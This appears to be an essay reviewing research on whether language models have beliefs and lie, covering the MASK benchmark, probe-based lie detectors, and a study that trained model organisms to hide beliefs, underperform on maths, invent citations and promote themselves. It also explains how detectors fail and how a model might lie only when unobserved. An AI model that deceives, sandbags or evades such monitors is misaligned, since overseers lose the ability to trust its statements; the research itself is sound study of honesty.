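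1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement, and the researchers record what it says.
2. They ask the model about the same proposition three times without pressure. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out what each reply implies about the proposition.
4. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the model counts as having no belief. Otherwise, a statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie.

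An evasive reply does not count as a lie. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched those of the automatic procedure on 86.4% of them.

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5%, DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5% and Grok 2 on 63.0%. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

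The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so evasive answers count towards it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model was openly honest in more than 46% of examples. Claude therefore either avoided the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of examples.

The consistency check suits interpretationism, the view that a belief is a pattern across many answers. But the pattern comes from separate conversations, while lying depends on what the speaker judges to be true at the time. The researchers avoided pressure prompts that offer new evidence, since these might change the model's belief. They also wrote the examples so that a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, but they did not check what the model intended. A model that had a correct belief but did not use it when answering, like Henry's belief about his car keys, would therefore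 count as a liar.

### One number behind sixteen answers

MASK takes it for granted that a capable model's neutral answers reveal something that also guides the rest of its behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking whether one number, the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to 16 different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

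- **Medicine.** Does a patient have chronic kidney disease?
- **Werewolf.** Is a certain player secretly a werewolf, in a game where players try to work out each other's roles?
- **Social science.** Will the average outcome be higher in one condition of an experiment than in the other?

Three of the prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. For the patients, one asked only whether to screen for the disease. Four told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%. Four offered a bet that gained r points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise, and four said that missing a case was r times as bad as screening a healthy person. The values of r were 19, 9, 4 and 2. Taking the bet, or screening, gives the best average result when the probability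 is above 1/(r + 1), so these prompts match the four thresholds.

Let z be the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of a yes to decision prompt j is given by

logit Pr(yes to j) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The number α_j reflects how readily the model says yes to prompt j, and β_j how strongly its answer depends on z. When a prompt asks for a numerical probability, the answer varies randomly around z:

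stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This distribution has a mean of z, and a larger φ means less variation. The 16 answers are independent once z is fixed, so everything they have in common must come from z.

For prompts that state or imply a threshold τ, Smolin and Wilder also used a version with the same α and β for every prompt:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

For example, suppose α = 0 and β = 2, so the odds of a yes are the square of the ratio of the odds of z to the odds of τ. A model agrees to screen a patient when the threshold is 10% and declines when it is 33.3%. We want to predict whether it would accept the bet that gains 19 points or loses one, which has a threshold of 5%. To keep the calculation short, let z be 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, each equally likely at first.

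| z | Chance of screening at 10% | Chance of declining at 33.3% | Chance of both | Share of the total | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.355 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.498 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.147 | 1.00 |

For z = 0.2, for example, the odds are 1/4, and the odds of a 10% threshold are 1/9. Their ratio is 9/4, whose square is about 5.1, so the chance of screening is 5.1/6.1, or 0.84. The two decisions make 0.2 the most likely of the three values. Averaging the last column, weighted by the shares, gives a 91% chance that the model accepts the bet.

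Smolin and Wilder fitted their equations to some of the cases and tested them on others. They predicted the decisions from the three likelihood answers, and then the likelihood answers from the decisions. They measured concordance, the fraction of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It was between 0.8 and 0.95 for highly capable models and much lower for less capable ones. In the most capable models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

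For the best models, predictions also stayed accurate when the equations were fitted to two domains and tested on the third, or fitted to two ways of posing the decision and tested on another. Weaker models often treated equivalent decisions differently, for instance by requiring a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. This inconsistency had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

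These results help with the test about kinds, which is whether systems with the same belief share something that supports predictions. Within a capable model, a degree of belief of 0.2 leads to much the same decisions whether it concerns a patient or a suspected werewolf. Two models that both follow the stated thresholds would also make similar decisions at 0.2, even if their weights were very different. But the prompts supplied the details of each case, so z measures an occurrent judgement. The experiment did not examine whether a model can gain or lose one standing belief at a time.

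### A model that lies consistently

Smolin and Wilder suggest that their results provide a foundation for tests such as MASK. But their equations cannot show that a model believes one thing and consistently says the opposite, because they tie z to the probability the model states. Suppose a model privately assigns each patient a probability x of having the disease. The table shows what the equations would imply for three ways the model could use x.

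| Probability stated | Decisions follow | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | Good fit, with z = x |
| 1 − x | 1 − x | Equally good fit, with z = 1 − x |
| 1 − x | x | Poor fit |

In the last row, the model lies about the patients but screens the right ones. It is less likely to screen a patient when it states a higher probability. The equations cannot represent this because every β_j must be positive, so the lying model would look like a model with no coherent beliefs.

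Allowing negative values would improve the fit but leave two explanations. The model might be lying about who is ill, or it might be sincere and have the goal of screening healthy people. As with the flight to Sydney, we can't infer the model's beliefs without assuming something about its goal.

A better approach is to use two numbers, so that what a model says can depend on one and what it does on the other. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second number, and it did not improve their predictions. But their prompts gave the models no reason to lie, so we would expect this result whether or not the method could detect lying. Researchers could test the method by including a reason to lie in some of the prompts, such as telling the model that the patient dreads bad news. If the model then lowers its stated probability but still recommends screening, lying would explain this better than a change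 of belief.

Adding variables would not help with the middle row, where the model says and does everything as if it believed the opposite. An interpretationist can reply that this model does believe the opposite, since nothing it does or would do suggests otherwise. Real liars usually act on the truth in some situations, such as when nobody is watching or when keeping up the lie would harm them. But if a model recognises every situation in which researchers could catch it, they will never observe the behaviour that would reveal its lie. What it would do unobserved might still determine what it believes, but researchers would have to look for evidence inside the model.

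### The reason a model gives for its choice

Accusations about reasons require more than a degree of belief. In Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, models chose between two options and named the factor that mattered most. One set of problems compared drugs by efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, each rated low, medium or high. Freedman and Toni fitted an equation to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others:

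logit Pr(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here d_f is how many levels better option A is on factor f, and β_f is the weight the model gives that factor. Suppose β₀ is 0 and the weights are 2 for efficacy, 1.5 for safety and 0.5 for durability. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, one level worse on safety and equal on adherence, the total is 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1. The model should choose A about 73% of the time, and efficacy is its main reason.

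Across four model families and three kinds of problem, the equation predicted 80.4% of the choices. The factor the model named matched the main reason according to the equation only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two factors had similar effects (42.0%) than when one had a clearly larger effect (11.0%).

Freedman and Toni also looked at 314 cases in which the factor identified by the equation differed from the one the model had named. Removing the equation's factor changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. They conclude that the models have "superficial beliefs", which are regular enough to predict choices but which the models can only partly report.

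A false explanation of this kind is not necessarily a lie, because the model may not know its reasons any better than the explanation suggests. The method is also limited because the weights describe what usually sways a model, which may not tell us why it made a particular choice. Similarly, we might know that Alice generally goes to her office to see her assistant without knowing why she went today. Removing a factor tests a single choice, but it runs into Clark's difficulty with back-up causes.

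### The network, the conversation or the persona

We also need to know whose behaviour to interpret. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates. One is the network itself, but Chalmers objects that a network defined by its weights never changes during a conversation and behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may run one conversation on computers in several cities and use a single chip for many conversations at once.

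Another candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread of the conversation, which continues even if the company switches to another model partway through. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because a model carries much more from word to word than the text. In Llama 3 70B, attention provides 64,000 separate links from the first 100 tokens to the next one, and some of what they carry resembles beliefs and intentions. A new model has to reread the text and form its own activations.

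Whether a reply is a lie could depend on whether the believer is the thread or the virtual instance. Suppose a chatbot knowingly gives a user the wrong capital city, and the company then switches the conversation to another model, which trusts the earlier reply and repeats it. If the believer is the thread, we might say that it has told the same lie twice. If it is the virtual instance, the second model has made an honest mistake.

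Personas complicate this further. Beckmann and Butlin describe a 2026 study by Lampinen and others in which a model's truth direction depended on its current persona, much as Ghosh's probe readings did. Beckmann and Butlin also ran a preliminary experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but edited the stored activations from the model's earlier replies, moving them towards its usual assistant persona. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a "language model" all ten times with it.

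A believer might be one persona within one conversation, or the same persona wherever the network adopts it. Beckmann and Butlin treat both as serious alternatives to the virtual instance and do not choose between them. One objection to identifying believers with personas is that a person can survive a complete change of character. Another is that a new persona still has access to what the previous one represented, so it would be connected to another mind from the start.

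The table applies these views to the chatbot that told one user "Canberra" and agreed with another who said "Sydney".

| Believer | What the two replies could mean |
|---|---|
| The network | One believer contradicted itself, so it may have lied |
| The virtual instance | Two believers may both have been sincere |
| A persona within one conversation | The same, and one conversation can contain several believers |
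| A persona across conversations | If the usual assistant gave both replies, one believer contradicted itself |

MASK compares a model's statement in one conversation with its answers in others. If each conversation is a separate believer, MASK compares what one believer says with what others believe, so a mismatch is evidence of lying only to the extent that they share beliefs. Smolin and Wilder measured how much they do. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they had a model write five separate lines of reasoning, and after each one they asked it five times for a probability. About half of the variation in its answers to a case depended on which line of reasoning it had followed. Answers given after one line of reasoning helped predict decisions made after another, but answers given after the same line as the decision usually predicted it better.

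A model's beliefs about facts it learned in training, such as the capital of Australia, probably vary less between conversations than its beliefs about whether a stranger is a werewolf. If a chatbot gives the same answer every time it is asked neutrally, it is reasonable to assume that it starts the next conversation with that belief. But it may not still hold the belief after a user has argued that the capital is Sydney. An interpreter would have to test that within the same conversation, for instance by asking the chatbot to book a flight to the city where parliament sits.

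## What lie detectors can establish when the model's belief is uncertain

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they already know to be lies and statements they know to be honest. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so they must decide what the model believed when it made each statement before they can score the detector. If it is unclear whether a network has such beliefs, it is also unclear how to label the statements.

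Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Suppose researchers label as lies 100 replies in which a chatbot contradicts its earlier correct answer, and compare them with 100 honest replies that repeat it. In 40 of the supposed lies, the user had persuaded the chatbot, so those replies were honest. A perfect detector flags the other 60 and nothing else. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of labelled lies it flags and the share of honest replies it passes, is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. A crude detector that flags every change of answer scores 1, so the researchers would choose the worse detector. Labels like these may partly explain why the truth probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic replies.

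### When a probe contradicts the answer

Some early studies treated a disagreement between a probe and a model's answer as a sign of lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe gives that answer only a 0.1 chance of being right. The paper sorts such disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were, using three sets of questions and two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model was unsure. If a model is 90% sure of a wrong answer and the probe gives the right answer a 55% chance, the probe is correct, but the disagreement is weak evidence that the model is hiding something.

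Liu and colleagues found many cases in which the model's answer and the probe were both confident and only the probe was right, but on only one set of questions. They called these cases "deception" to match earlier papers, but noted that such a mismatch doesn't show that the model believes one thing and chooses to say another. On science questions, combining GPT-J's answers with the probe's readings gave 90.5% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the probe alone and 84.1% for the answers alone. The answers and the probe seem to draw on partly different information, which could produce a mismatch without any intention to mislead.

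Whether a model's activations appear to hold more knowledge than its output also depends on how researchers ask for an answer. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, computed a direction from wrong answers to right ones in each of five small models, using 50 labelled questions. On factual tests, choosing the answer furthest along this direction was up to 32 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer whose wording the model gave the highest probability. But a model can give the wording of a right answer a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. Letting it pick a lettered option might bring out more of what it knows, so the gap is weak evidence that the models held knowledge they could not express.

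The gap was largest, at 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This matters for honesty because models may be repeating misconceptions they represent as false. But a direction learned from ordinary factual questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, and one learned from TruthfulQA's own answers might partly detect how the correct answers are worded.

Even an accurate probe may not detect what its own model believes. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On standard tests, probes that used other models' activations did about as well as probes that used the model's own. They suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. If so, such a probe may instead measure how hard the question is.

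Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, find that some false answers have activations that largely overlap with those of true answers. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. This overlap makes errors harder to detect, but a lie detector should not flag honest mistakes. To check whether it was right not to flag a false answer, we would again need to know what the model believed.

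### Why the labels are uncertain

Researchers often find out what a model believes in one conversation and assume it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues tested this assumption by telling Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They infer that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, so its false claim was probably honest.

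Other prompts seem to lead models to act out a role. In a scenario from the MASK benchmark, a secret service agent must tell the president whether classified documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, and described the agent snapping to attention and holding the president's gaze. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, its most common guesses included AI safety researchers. Gemini may have treated the scenario as fiction, and an actor who says something false on stage is not lying to the audience. But it is equally possible that Gemini had not considered whether the scenario was real until the researchers asked about it.

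A trained reflex can also look like a strategy. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to any user called Alice, and the model may do this without representing what Alice will think. Smith and colleagues also describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, chose a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. This looks like an attempt to refuse while following the format instruction, since the explanation would defeat any attempt to fool the user.

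Two later papers address the uncertainty by defining what counts as belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which reports that detectors fail under role-play, uses a "default belief". The researchers ask the usual assistant persona each question five times, with no reason to lie, and keep only the questions it answers correctly and consistently. If the model contradicts that answer while playing a character, they count the reply as a lie. This makes the labels easy to check, but the definition assumes that a model playing a character still believes what the assistant believes.

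*Telling FIBS* (2026) requires the model to believe, in the context where it makes a statement, that the statement is false. The paper accepts that a model believes a claim if, among other possible grounds, it predicts a body of training text well and could not do so without internalising the claim. That is reasonable evidence of a standing belief, but weaker evidence that the belief was active in a particular reply. Henry's memory of his car keys, for example, was stored but not active when he searched the bedroom. The paper reports that probes effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that models don't put into words. This is more encouraging than most results, but how encouraging it is depends partly on how firmly the researchers could establish belief in each case.

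### Training models to lie and checking that they do

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, aims to provide stronger evidence of belief. The paper points out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The model might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex. The study surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a behaviour such as lying, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

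Existing labels have problems too. One test counts a model as lying if it answers a question about dangerous science correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly in a harmful one. When another model checked the answer key, it rejected the official answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Some of the answers labelled as lies may therefore have been true. Llama 3.3 70B, a common choice for building model organisms, also gave unreliable reports about itself. Before it was trained in any of four hidden behaviours, it confessed to them on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

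Cooney and colleagues then built 13 model organisms from those two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some believe the user is female, or male, but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English, invent citations about AI safety, or subtly promote themselves over rival models. To make them, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and collected a model's replies under those instructions. Another model made small corrections to the replies, and the researchers then trained the original model on them without the instructions.

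These models write out their reasoning before they reply. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, one model reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it reasons that it knows the user is female but should deny knowing, then replies that it has no information. The researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

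The researchers had trained the models on such reasoning, so the models might have been reciting it without it affecting anything else they did. They therefore tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief would matter but nobody asked about it. The gender models built on the older Qwen acted on the belief in 60% of cases, and those built on the newer one in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. This is like asking a chatbot to book a flight after it has agreed that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because a belief should affect more than the statement in dispute.

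### Four detectors

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and reply and rates how likely it is that the model lied. The Apollo probe, trained on simple facts under honest and deceptive instructions, reads the model's activations during the reply. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The Unrelated Questions method tests for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects.

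The first test used prompted lies. Each of 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, was asked trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, but this time it was told to lie or given some reason to. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. The judge depended heavily on having written reasoning to read. It scored 0.98 on several of the most capable models but only 0.52–0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which do not reason in writing before they reply.

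The trained liars were much harder for the other three detectors. The table gives median balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained liars. The score is partly an artefact of selection, because the judge reads the model's reasoning and the researchers had selected lies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Lies without such reasoning were excluded, so the score is little evidence of how well the judge would detect them. Smith and colleagues had warned of this problem, arguing that written reasoning is a sound way to label lies in current models but that it classes any deception the model doesn't write down as honest.

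The low scores could mean that many of the trained models did not believe what the researchers supposed. By the arithmetic in the first example, a perfect detector would score 0.65 if the models had been sincere in 70% of the labelled lies. That would be surprising after the checks on their reasoning and on new tasks. Cooney and colleagues tested the detectors more directly in a control experiment, in which they told an untrained Qwen model the user's gender in its instructions and ordered it to deny knowing. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and Unrelated Questions 0.51. The belief came from the prompt, so those detectors fail on this kind of lie even when training has not altered the model's beliefs.

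The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 in the control, so its drop on the trained version probably comes from the training. The experiment can't show whether training moved the signal somewhere the probe doesn't measure or produced a denial that the model no longer represents as a lie.

The Apollo probe also failed partly because of its threshold. Its AUC on the trained liars was 0.75, so it usually scored lies above honest replies, which means the activations still contained some information about lying. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot replies, and that threshold barely separated lies from honest replies on the new material.

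### What a detector's verdict is worth

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can help auditors decide where to look, even if it only detects something correlated with lying. The strong hope is that it can support claims such as "there is less than a 5% probability that this model believes it has a goal to escape". They think current methods may fulfill the weak hope but are far from fulfilling the strong one.

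An auditor can't tell from balanced accuracy alone how far to trust a detector's verdict. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 replies are lies. The table compares two imaginary detectors, each with a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

| | Lies flagged | Honest replies flagged | Chance that a flagged reply is a lie | Chance that an unflagged reply is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 65 of 100 | 315 of 900 | 17% | 5.6% |
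| Detector 2 | 31 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 78% | 7.2% |

An alarm from the second detector is good reason to investigate. If either detector raises no alarm, the chance of a lie falls only from 10% to somewhere above 5%. These figures also hold only if the detector works as well on the model under investigation as it did in testing. Researchers can test it only on lies they can recognise independently, and such lies may be easier to detect. Cooney and colleagues call this a form of circularity, since establishing that a model secretly believes something is itself a kind of lie detection. They also did not train any model to evade the detectors, and all the models they trained to lie were versions of two closely related models.

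### Why correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

Developers would have less need of a lie detector if they could train a model to be honest. Friedl and colleagues prove a limit on such training. They assume that the model's beliefs form a causal model of the world with the same variables its developers use, and that the AI model is never wrong about what it directly observes.

During training, an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's best guess. An honest model reports what it thinks is most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" reports what the evaluator will think. The earlier example of judging computer code can illustrate this, with 1,000 programs and a model that can judge every one correctly.

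| The engineers' labels | Reward for the honest model | Reward for the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong about 10 programs, in a predictable way | 990 | 1,000 |

In the second row, the simulator gets more reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every model that performs as well as possible in training is dishonest. The impossibility theorem concerns the first row, where the feedback is perfect. The training method may still produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the method does not favor one model over another when both perform equally well in training.

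The theorem shows only that this may happen, not how often. It also doesn't rule out training methods that favour honesty, which might work because an honest model is simpler to learn or because developers reward the model partly for what its activations show. Rewarding activations requires a detector that reads belief correctly, and a similar ambiguity can affect the detector. If engineers label all its training examples, it might learn to read what the engineers would say instead of what the model believes.

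The result assumes that models have beliefs, so it does not support the view that they lack them. The system it describes has a definite belief about every program, performs perfectly throughout training, and later reports something other than what it believes.

### A missing signal and a missing belief

Only some of the possible explanations for why a detector does not flag a false statement involve a lie. The table lists evidence that could favour each explanation if a chatbot agreed that the capital of Australia is Sydney.

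| Explanation | Did it lie? | Evidence that would favour this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user persuaded it | No | It books a flight to Sydney for someone visiting parliament |
| It has a trained reflex to agree | No, if its information about Canberra was idle | It agrees whatever the audience or the stakes, and nothing about Canberra is active when it replies |
| The detector misses its belief | Yes, if it meant to mislead | It books Canberra, or another method finds the belief active during the reply |
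| Nothing settles what it believed | The question has no clear answer | Tests of its behaviour and its activations keep favouring different answers, even when researchers know the system well |

Only the last row would support Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument. A poor detector score isn't enough to establish that row, because researchers would first have to rule out the others. The control experiment with the user's gender puts the failures of the Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions in the third row.

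A belief might also leave no common signal for a detector to find. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can predict these moves, although the program may find each one by a fresh search through possible positions and have no internal representation of "discovered attack". If a model's lies were like this, a probe trained on some of them might not catch the rest. Smith and colleagues, who take the interpretationist view, could still ascribe beliefs to such a model, but a philosopher who thinks every belief needs its own inner representation would say the model had no beliefs.

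It can be clear that someone has a belief even when the content of that belief is vague. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who arrives at work without her keycard and says she left it at home. There may be no fact about whether she believes it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. She would still be lying if she told the receptionist it was in her bag.
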